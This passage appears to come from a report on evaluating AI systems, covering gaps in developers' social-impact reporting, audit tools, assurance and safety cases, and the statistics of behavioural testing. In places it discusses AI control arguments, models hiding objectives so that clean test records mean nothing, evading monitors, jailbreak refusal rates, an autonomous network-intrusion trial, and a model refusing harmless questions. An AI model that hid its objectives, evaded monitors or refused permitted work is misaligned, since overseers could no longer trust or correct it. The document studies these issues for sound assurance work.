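The EU code's four risks leave out much of what AI systems do to society. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that they hardly cover fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under manipulation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses seven dimensions of social impact, including bias, privacy and environmental harm. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly papers and leaderboards by outsiders.

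Sixteen annotators scored how much detail each report gave on each dimension. A score of 0 means the report describes no evaluation, 1 means a vague mention, 2 means concrete results without a clear method, and 3 means enough detail to understand the evaluation. For environmental and financial costs, a report could also earn a 1 by giving technical details that might let a reader estimate the cost, such as the type of chip and the running time. When two annotators independently scored the same 390 items, they agreed on 85% of them.

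| Dimension | Release reports with no evaluation | Average score of release reports (0 to 3) | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.70 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.91 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 0.72 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.66 | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.28 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.54 | 164 |
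| Labour of data workers and content moderators | 92% | 0.12 | 0 |

The averages in this table combine the paper's quarterly figures, weighted by the number of models. Release reports average 0.56 across all dimensions. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues give 2.64 for outsiders' reporting and 0.77 for developers' reporting as a whole, which apparently includes what developers published later.

Developers' release reports do score lower than outside studies, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. The researchers found outside studies by searching for terms such as "bias" or "privacy", so nearly every study they found had something to report on the relevant dimension. Release reports got a zero for each dimension they did not address. Those that do address a dimension score about 1.7 on average. Roughly half of the gap is therefore due to developers leaving dimensions out, and the rest to their giving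 less detail on the ones they cover.

The scores also measure how detailed the reporting is rather than how good the evaluation is, so a thorough account of a badly designed bias test could earn a 3. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, warns that developers could use high completeness scores to suggest their evaluations are rigorous.

Reporting on environmental impact has fallen sharply. The average score was about 1.7 for models released in 2022, about 0.6 in 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025. Part of the fall could come from new developers who never reported much, since the sample includes 17 models from 2022 and 74 from 2024. But Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found declines within individual companies too. Meta, for example, gave detailed results on bias for its early OPT and Llama models, but only vague mentions for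 its most recent model in the sample. The overall trend for bias is less clear, as the average fell from 0.9 in 2022 to 0.6 in 2024, then rose to 1.1 in the third quarter of 2025, though that quarter included only 11 models.

Some of the missing results appear later. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and the model's fairness results came out a year and a half afterwards. By then, many customers will already have chosen a model.

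The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked on models or evaluations, recruited through their own contacts. An employee of one company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that "the environment has become a touchy subject", and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Ten interviews cannot show how common these motives are, but the motives fit the decline in environmental reporting, which developers had already shown they could do.

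Outsiders can test a released model for bias or offensive content, but they cannot observe how the developer made it. Only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, how much computing power it used, what the work cost, and how many people labelled data, in which countries and under what conditions. Outsiders' estimates of financial costs for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google all average 1.0. Developers sometimes lack the facts themselves. One interviewee complained that some providers of computing power will not reveal a data centre's postcode, although its environmental impact depends partly on its location.

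Two smaller studies also found that disclosure is patchy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the amount of safety language in a model card, the document that describes a released model, depends more on who developed the model than on how popular it is. Many cards warn that a model may produce harmful content but do not explain how this was tested. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) searched the public documents of 14 image and video generators for mentions of child sexual abuse material. Of the generators with a model card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety. Midjourney and several other popular systems had no public card. The paper cautions that missing documentation does not mean safeguards are missing.

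The two large counts provide little evidence about the evaluations that matter most for catastrophic risks. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues looked at reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research had produced with developers, but excluded them because they concern subjects such as biosecurity. Prandi and colleagues left out this kind of work because it isn't part of the standard public evidence. Since both studies exclude the specialists' work, their results don't show that hardly anybody tests for dangerous capabilities.

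### Tools for auditors

In an older survey, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. The tools include checklists and guidebooks as well as software, and most are in English and come from Western organisations. The researchers stopped collecting in September 2023, so the survey is best read as a record of the field at that time.

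Of these tools, 184 helped auditors set or manage standards and 116 helped them analyse a system's performance. Far fewer helped them discover harms (43), collect data (42), campaign for changes after an audit (13), get controlled access to a developer's models or data (12), or communicate results (2). Few of the standards tools could be used to check a claim. They included 75 statements of principle, and only 8% came with code or data. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) similarly argues that the methods for putting ethical principles into practice are often left unspecified.

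*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a survey of 435 tools that uses the same seven audit stages. The survey appears to be a later version of the same study rather than an independent recount.

The number of tools is a poor guide to what auditors lack. Two tools for communicating results may be enough, because an auditor can publish a report with ordinary software. But the practitioners still wanted clearer and more consistent standards, even with 184 tools for standards available.

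One of the most frequent complaints in the interviews was that data was hard to get. Companies had built three quarters of the tools that provide controlled access, which left auditors dependent on the firms they were auditing. One auditor from a civil society group said that access usually goes to people willing to say nice things about the technology. Some journalists instead used their own software to collect data from websites, but it broke often and took a lot of work to maintain.

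### Sorting the gaps by type

The studies report several kinds of gap together. Sorting them by gap type gives a more useful list of what would have to change.

| Reported gap | Gap type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for evading oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI research | Method is not validated | Specialists test for dangerous capabilities, but a test that finds nothing is hard to interpret without known error rates |
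| Tests for collusion and conflict between AI systems | Method is not validated | Benchmarks exist, but benchmarks for agents can contradict one another |
| Tests for CBRN and cyber capabilities | Method is not validated | Public benchmarks exist, but a score does not establish how much real harm a model could enable |
| Developers' reports on bias and unequal performance | Method is not used | Outsiders publish detailed tests that developers could run |
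| Developers' reports on privacy | Method is not validated | Outsiders test for leaks of training data, but reliable methods are scarce |
| Environmental costs | Method is not used by developers; access is missing for outsiders | Developers used to report these costs, and outsiders need their data |
| Financial costs and labour conditions | Access is missing | The developer and its contractors hold the records |
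| Tools for examining a developer's models and data | Access is missing | Software alone cannot make a developer open its systems |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues attribute the gap on labour to a lack of reliable methods, but their appendix lists several standards for judging the conditions of data workers, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. An auditor with access to contracts, pay records and workers could apply these today. Bias is harder to classify than the table suggests, because developers' tests of a model may miss unfair treatment that arises only in a particular use. One interviewee said that there are no evaluations for bias because it depends so much on context.

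The type of gap can also depend on who wants the information. A developer mostly needs to decide to publish its energy use, whereas an outside researcher needs a law or an agreement that makes the developer share its data. Funding research into better ways of measuring emissions would help both less than disclosure would.

The table does not list any claim as having no method. No count of benchmarks, reports or tools could justify such an entry, because researchers may miss a method however widely they search. Showing that no method exists requires an argument from the claim itself. For example, no number of test questions could establish that a model could not evade its monitors under any circumstances.

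## An assurance case, from claim to evidence

A test result supports a claim only if an argument connects the two. Somebody has to explain why the bank can infer anything about next month's customers from the refund agent's 970 payments on 1,000 past requests. An assurance case sets out that explanation in full so that others can look for weak points.

The practice comes from industries in which failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), from the 1970s a case had to include an argument for how the design, checks and tests together make the system safe, and in the 1990s engineers began to organise this argument around explicit claims. The case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer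 to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

### One branch of the refund agent's case

The top claim, taken from the bank's grid, is that the agent pays at least 95% of valid requests for under £200 without help from staff. The claim's context limits it to requests in English from personal customers over the next six months. The assessor then breaks the claim into smaller claims that people can check separately, a step called decomposition.

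One of these smaller claims is that the agent paid 970 of the 1,000 test requests, and the test log is enough to establish this. Supporting the top claim requires three more smaller claims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judged correctly which test requests were valid | A second team judged 200 of the requests again without seeing the first verdicts | Both teams worked from the same outdated refund rules |
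| The test requests resemble those that customers will send | A comparison with last month's requests, by amount and type of complaint | The bank has since started to sell travel insurance |
| The agent in service runs the version of the model that the assessor tested | The supplier's written promise | The supplier updates its models without telling customers |

The argument step is the reasoning that leads from the subclaims to the top claim. If the agent did well on typical, correctly judged requests, and nobody has changed it since, it should do about as well in service. This reasoning assumes that no other difference between the test and real use matters. For example, the agent might fail when thousands of customers write at once, which a test with one request at a time would not reveal. The assessor should therefore record the assumption as a side claim, which needs its own evidence.

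A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. To investigate the defeater about travel insurance, the bank could test the agent on 200 valid travel insurance requests. If the agent pays only 150, the bank has to either improve the agent or send these requests to staff and exclude them from the claim's context.

The supplier's promise leaves a residual doubt, one that remains after everyone has done what they reasonably can. For refunds under £200, the bank might accept that doubt and record who accepted it and why.

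An agent that paid every request, valid or not, would satisfy the top claim, so the full case needs another branch about invalid requests.

### Two notations and a stricter method

Engineers usually draw such arguments as trees. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues describe as the most used graphical notation, a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds the strategy for supporting it, and a circle holds the evidence, called a solution. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols, and a hollow diamond marks a goal that still needs work. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) produces much the same tree, with plainer names for its parts.

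A diagram makes missing support easy to see, but a tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument or no argument at all. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published CAE case for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Its diagram puts the evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient.

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 keeps the CAE tree but sets stricter rules for its contents. Authors build the argument from five standard kinds of step, and each step should be deductive wherever possible, so that the subclaims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. Authors therefore have to state side claims like the one about heavy traffic. The premises may still be false, but each doubt is then about a specific premise that somebody can investigate.

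Evidence also has to discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure of its weight that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a good test result has a probability of 0.9 when the agent is competent and 0.1 when it isn't, the weight is 0.8. The weight is zero when the two probabilities are equal, as with a clean test record if the model could hide its objective perfectly. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend asking the question in words, with answers such as "low" or "high", rather than inventing precise probabilities.

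In one of their examples, an analyst supports a claim about reliability with a report that a system "passed N tests". But even an unreliable system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts its failures, so the analyst changes the claim to N successive successes and no other failures. The bank should likewise ask its supplier how many times it ran the test, because a score of 970 means much less if the supplier ran it ten times and sent only the best result.

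The method includes searching for defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a batch of wrongly refused customers. An undercutting defeater doesn't show that the claim is false but breaks its link to the evidence, as the ten secret test runs would. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the top claim is false. They call a case indefeasible when its writers have resolved or knowingly accepted every doubt they identified, and no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain that a defeater leaves the claim it concerns, and every claim above it, unsupported until somebody resolves the defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt.

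### Types of claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the parts of AI safety cases into deliberately overlapping types. It distinguishes three types of claim. An assertion-based claim is that a system is safe, or at least as safe as some other system. A constrained claim limits this to certain conditions, as the refund agent's claim does. A capability-based claim is that a system is safe because there is something it cannot do, either because of outside controls or because of the model itself.

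They divide arguments into six types, though their abstract lists only five.

| Argument type | Reasoning | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Several safeguards together meet the safety criteria | A spending limit and a daily check by staff would each catch an oversized refund |
| Comparative | The system is no worse than a baseline | The agent wrongly refuses no more customers than staff do |
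| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit | Expected losses stay under £10,000 a month |
| Causal or explanatory | Somebody found the cause of a failure and removed it | The agent misread American dates, and converting them first ended the errors |
| Capability-oriented | The system cannot do the harmful thing | The agent has no tool for paying money into a new account |
| Normative | The system conforms to a recognised standard | The bank manages the agent under an international standard for AI |

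The capability-oriented type covers different claims that an assessor should keep apart. Lee and colleagues' examples include a system that cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it, and a model whose safety training makes it refuse forbidden requests in every scenario tested. Only the first would justify an inability claim, because a model that refuses may still have the capability, and somebody may find a prompt or a little further training that brings it out.

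Lee and colleagues' seven families of evidence are easier to tell apart.

| Evidence family | What it includes | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Tests, red-teaming, studies of users | The run on 1,000 past requests |
| Comparative | Benchmarks against people or other systems | Staff decisions on the same requests |
| Model-based | Calculations and simulations of risk | Simulated losses if the error rate doubled |
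| Expert-derived | Structured judgement, scenario exercises | Fraud investigators' estimates of how criminals might exploit the agent |
| Formal methods | Mathematical proofs about software | A proof that the payment software rejects any refund of £200 or more |
| Operational and field data | Logs, incident records | Complaints from the first three months |
| Mechanistic | Examination of a model's internals | A search for internal signals that precede refusals |

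The field relies heavily on empirical evidence. In Lee and colleagues' mapping, about 40 studies explicitly use it, and only six use mechanistic evidence. No more than a tenth of the studies link their claims to monitoring after release, although a supplier's update can make earlier test results obsolete.

These families describe where evidence comes from, but not how firmly it settles a question. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, addresses this with a framework for using AI in safety-critical engineering. Any guarantee depends on certain conditions, which Tan calls obligations, and each obligation has one of four kinds of evidence behind it:

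- A *proof* is mathematical, such as the one about the refund limit.
- *Empirical* evidence is data with some statistical uncertainty, such as the 970 payments.
- *Organisational* evidence is a recorded decision by somebody with the authority to make it, such as the bank's acceptance of the supplier's promise.
- An *engineering assumption* has reviews, tests or experience behind it but no proof. The assumption that past requests resemble future ones is an example.

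Tan says that only a proof "discharges" an obligation. Other kinds of evidence satisfy it "with stated evidence", so the doubt stays on record. Organisational evidence differs most from the rest, because a manager's signature shows that somebody accepted a risk but is no evidence of how large the risk is. Among Lee and colleagues' seven families, proofs belong mainly to formal methods, although the mechanistic family also includes proofs about parts of a system.

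Even a proof covers only the formal version of a requirement. The payment software might provably reject every refund of £200 or more and still let the agent pay one customer £199 forty times. Tan therefore treats the match between the requirement and its formal version as a separate obligation that needs its own evidence.

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written design program passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that a finer calculation would give the same values, so the stress criteria were not passed and went to an engineer for judgement. This was a single demonstration by the framework's own creator, who does not claim that it shows the workflow or the wing to be safe.

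### Arguments for frontier models

Barrett and colleagues describe a sequence of arguments that developers might need as their models become more capable. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is unable to cause the harm in question. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model has this ability but claims that safeguards prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause the harm even if it could. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people already have good reason to trust.

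Once a model can cause the harm, the developer needs one of the other three arguments. Evidence for these is harder to obtain. A trustworthiness argument, for example, requires the developer to rule out hidden objectives.

Barrett and colleagues examine a published template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This divides into two subclaims, that the model would give attackers no extra help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Testers can investigate conventional attacks directly, but they cannot test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

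The template therefore relies on monitoring after release. In a more detailed hypothetical version by Barrett and colleagues, the developer detects any novel attack within a day, revises the safety case within five days, and takes the model offline within one more day. This version also includes the claim that no novel attack in the past has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection.

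Writing the argument out like this exposes several weak points. The three periods add up to exactly seven days, so the argument needs a side claim that no time passes between them. Barrett and colleagues include, as a defeater, evidence that staff would not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. The historical figure also leaves out damage done before detection, and it comes from attacks that AI may not have assisted.

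More fundamentally, nobody can be sure of detecting a new kind of attack. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for any remaining doubt, but the risk is hard to estimate when the attack is new. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers may have to emphasize resilience more. This branch also now depends on the developer reacting in time to a new kind of attack that the model might enable. It is therefore no longer an inability argument, and it needs evidence about the developer's staff and procedures.

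### Putting a number on confidence

A board that has to approve the refund agent may want to know how likely the argument is to be sound. Suppose the assessor puts the probability of each of the three subclaims in the table at 90%, and treats the test log and the side claim as certain. If the subclaims are independent and the argument needs all of them, the probability that all three hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

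or about 73%. Averaging the three figures would wrongly suggest 90%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the three subclaims could only be false together, the probability that all are true would be 90%. If no two could be false at once, it would be 70%, or 100% minus the 10% doubt in each subclaim. Assurance 2.0 allows either multiplying the probabilities or subtracting the doubts in this way, a method called the sum of doubts. The sum of doubts gives a safe lower limit however the subclaims are related, although Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume independence.

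A shared flaw that the assessor has overlooked is more serious. For example, one language model might have selected the test requests, judged which were valid, and confirmed that the agent's version was unchanged. If the original estimates left out a 10% chance that a fault in this model invalidates all three supports, the 73% falls to about 66%.

The effect is larger when the supports are alternatives, any one of which would be enough. Three independent supports at 90% give 99.9%, because all three would have to fail. If a single flaw accounts for all the doubt, the three together still give only 90%. Britto (2026), in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, warns that this can happen when AI agents write software, because the code, its specification and its tests may all come from the same family of models and repeat the same mistake.

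Overall confidence falls as an argument gains more parts. One small fragment of the cyber case has seven parts that need a probability. Barrett and colleagues calculate that each part would need about 99.3% for the fragment to reach 95% overall. If each part has 90%, multiplying the probabilities gives 48%, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% gives 30%. An author who states more assumptions usually gets a lower figure than one who leaves them unstated, even though the longer case is more honest. Assurance 2.0 permits manual corrections for this, which Barrett and colleagues describe as ad hoc and subjective.

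Other methods have done no better. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Graydon and Holloway made small changes to the examples in 12 proposals for calculating confidence and found that every proposal could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby expect their own method to escape this criticism because they apply it only to arguments that have already passed a check for soundness. According to Barrett and colleagues, they still attach little significance to the absolute figures and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively.

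One alternative is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 8|10 means a case's authors have resolved eight of the ten defeaters they identified. This avoids invented probabilities, but a trivial defeater counts as much as a fatal one, and authors who search less thoroughly will have fewer to resolve. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) takes the view that no single measurement can capture confidence.

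Barrett and colleagues also tried having language models simulate a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate. Tan cites research that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, so a panel of them may agree on a wrong answer.

Confidence estimates in safety cases lack the validation that an established method requires. A weather forecaster can check whether forecasts made with 90% confidence come true nine times in ten. Checking confidence in safety cases the same way would require many past cases whose claims later proved true or false, and for rare disasters there may never be enough.

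### Authors who argue for their own system

A developer who writes a safety case wants it to succeed, and may look for evidence that favours the system. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a team that measures a dangerous capability with tasks that are unlikely to bring it out. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that writing safety cases harms how developers think, and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence.

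Barrett and colleagues answer the worry about bias by comparing the process to a trial, in which the prosecution's bias offsets the defence's. The team making the case challenges it first, followed by colleagues from elsewhere in the company and then outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which an outside review discovered a risk of accidental launch. The comparison holds only if the challengers have enough time and access, and outside evaluators of frontier models have sometimes had less than a week.

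Feakins and colleagues reply differently to Greenblatt's objection, which they think applies to safety cases done badly. They use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision already made. They argue that in established practice, engineers begin the case early in development, use it to decide which hazards to remove, and update it until the system is retired. Most published work on frontier AI instead focuses on the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not merely because it passed its tests.

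The comparison holds only in part, because an engineer can often calculate from a design how an engine will behave, while developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Developers still make relevant decisions earlier, such as whether to change the training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, and an assurance case started at release can easily leave those decisions out.

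Safety engineers also disagree about whether a safety case should face a formal opposing case. Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals to review a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, and note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But they also explain that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against using both, or against the countercases that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

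### How safe is safe enough

A sound argument can still leave open whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some industries have published limits. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, so developers decide for themselves when they have done enough.

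Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. These thresholds don't specify how much risk may remain after the safeguards are added. Many developers also argue from marginal risk, which is how much a system changes the risk compared with a baseline, but they choose different baselines.

The choice of baseline can decide whether the new agent passes. If last year's refund agent paid 93% of valid requests and experienced staff pay 98%, a new agent that pays 97% improves on the old agent but falls short of the staff. If the bank instead compares each version with the one before and tolerates a drop of half a percentage point each time, ten approved updates could lower the rate from 97% to 92%. Lee and colleagues also found many comparative claims with no statement of whether anyone had ever shown the baseline system to be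 safe.

A limit on risk also needs a matching requirement for confidence. Suppose a developer argues that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each year, and the argument is 95% likely to be sound. If it is unsound, the risk might be one in a thousand. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 20,000, which is some 50 times the risk claimed. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument, so a stricter limit on the claimed risk would achieve little without a stronger case.

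*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points to recent proposals for numerical tiers of risk and for modelling how particular harms would occur. These would let a developer state a probability inside the top claim and argue for it. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer this approach when the goal is a number. Someone still has to choose the limit. Research can inform that choice by estimating harms and benefits, but how much risk the public should bear, and who may decide this on its behalf, are political questions.

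### Language models as reviewers

Assurance cases can run to hundreds of pages, so reviewers may be tempted to check the presentation and neglect the reasoning. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether language models could help with reviews. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four human-written GSN cases, for a lane management system, a pump for pain medication, a messaging server and part of a self-driving system. The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard, which range from following the argument to finding defeaters. Using three prompt styles and running each combination five times produced 960 reviews.

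The models gave similar average ratings, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 5 is totally flawed, but their individual ratings hardly agreed. Agreement corrected for chance ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Such measures can look low when most ratings fall on the same few values, so the models may often have differed by only a point. Even so, a bank could not treat agreement between the models as confirmation that its assurance case is good.

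The reviews contained some useful criticism. DeepSeek-R1 flagged a claim in the pump's case that the danger of an overdose had been reduced, which had no evidence to support it, and GPT-4.1 found every duplicated label in the same case. Other reviews referred to elements that did not exist or overlooked unsupported claims. Gemini 2.0 Flash mixed up two claims that shared a label and reported that one lacked evidence when it had some.

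Step-by-step instructions helped considerably. With a worked example added, DeepSeek-R1's reviews averaged 1.95 across informativeness, coherence and usefulness, on a scale where 1 is best. They were less useful for finding defeaters, the task that most needs a critical reader, where they scored 3.0.

One researcher rated all 960 reviews, following guidelines agreed with a colleague but without a list of the real flaws to check them against. The study therefore does not show what share of serious flaws the models miss. It also used models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A better test would plant known flaws, including subtle ones such as a shared source of error, in sound cases and count how many each reviewer finds and how many it invents. Human reviewers could take the same test.

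## Tests of behaviour

Most evidence about AI systems comes from giving a system inputs and recording what it does. Testers use benchmarks and red-teaming. They also run agent trials, in which they give an agent a goal and tools, usually in a simulated environment, and record whether it reaches the goal. This evidence strongly supports some claims but is nearly worthless for others.

### What tests establish well

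A test can show that a capability is present, because one success is enough. In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's newest model could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in earlier networks of this kind, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts.

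According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error in AISI's trial gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no login details, but they started in much the same position as an attacker with a foothold inside the network. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The trial therefore shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened but undefended network from a foothold inside it, but not that it can get in from outside or avoid detection. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

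Tests are also good at measuring how often a system fails on a defined population, a specified set of cases from which testers draw their sample. The refund agent's 970 payments on 1,000 past requests are evidence of this kind. A failure rate means little unless the population is known. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra resists those prompts better. But a criminal can try many prompts and keep the one that works. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would probably succeed within eight attempts.

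Tests can measure differences between groups just as well, given enough cases. Suppose the bank finds that its agent pays 94% of valid requests from customers who write in imperfect English and 97% of those from other customers. With 500 requests from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points, so the agent probably does treat the groups differently. With 100 from each group, the interval would run from about −3 to 9 points, and the bank could not tell whether the agent treats them differently.

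### One good answer and sixteen

An accuracy figure may not show how a system's failures are distributed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time.

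The researchers then calculated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four answers to each of its four questions. If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *c*. This is 1 when all six answers are correct, but one mistake lowers it to 1/3. The family's score is the product of the four results. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, and individual scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

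The measure also magnifies differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be correct. The single-try figure matters to a customer who sends the refund agent one request, but somebody who relies on a model for a long series of steps, where one error could ruin the result, needs consistency.

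Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. If its errors had been independent, its 97.8% accuracy per answer would have led it to answer a question correctly all 16 times in about 70% of cases, but it did so in 92.4%. Asking such a model the same question again therefore adds much less information than asking a new one.

None of these figures is an error rate for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had failed it and at least three of four people had solved the original version. The figures also depend on what counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a few harmless questions, and without those refusals its score for whole families would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%. An assessor should define failure before the test. For the refund agent, passing a valid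 request to staff counts as a failure under the claim about payment without help, but it would be a success under a claim about avoiding wrong refusals.

### What a clean record supports

The bank may also want to claim that its agent almost never pays a refund to the wrong person. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 test requests without making this mistake. Its true failure rate might be zero, or it might be higher and the test, by chance, included no failures.

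If each trial independently fails with probability *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
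| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The limit means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in 20 runs of 3,000 trials would produce no failures. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%, because that chance also depends on what the bank had reason to believe before the test.

A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 trials. The bank would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failure, to get back to 0.1%. If it repairs the agent instead, it has to restart the count because the repaired agent is a new system.

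The calculation relies on three conditions. The trials have to be independent, so running 500 requests six times each does not give 3,000 independent trials. If the agent makes the same mistake each time a request is repeated, as GPT-6.2 Astra mostly did, the runs count as little more than 500 trials, and the limit is about 0.6%. The requests also have to resemble those the agent will receive in service. Finally, the testers have to notice every failure. If their checks miss half of the wrong payments, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

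Checking answers is often harder than expected. In Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, a language model graded the answers. A second model reviewed those marked wrong and flagged about 3% as possibly right. This review did not cover the answers marked correct, so it did not measure how many mistakes the first model let through, and those mistakes could hide failures behind a clean record.

Checking also limits how many trials the bank can run. It could probably run three million test requests without much trouble, but if a member of staff spent three minutes establishing the right outcome for each, the work would take 150,000 hours. Agent trials are also expensive to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). At that price, 3,000 trials would cost about $500,000,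 and three million about $500 million.

### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers ran into this problem long before modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined software for uses such as flight control. The required failure probability for such software can be one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, which makes the wait about 114,000 years.

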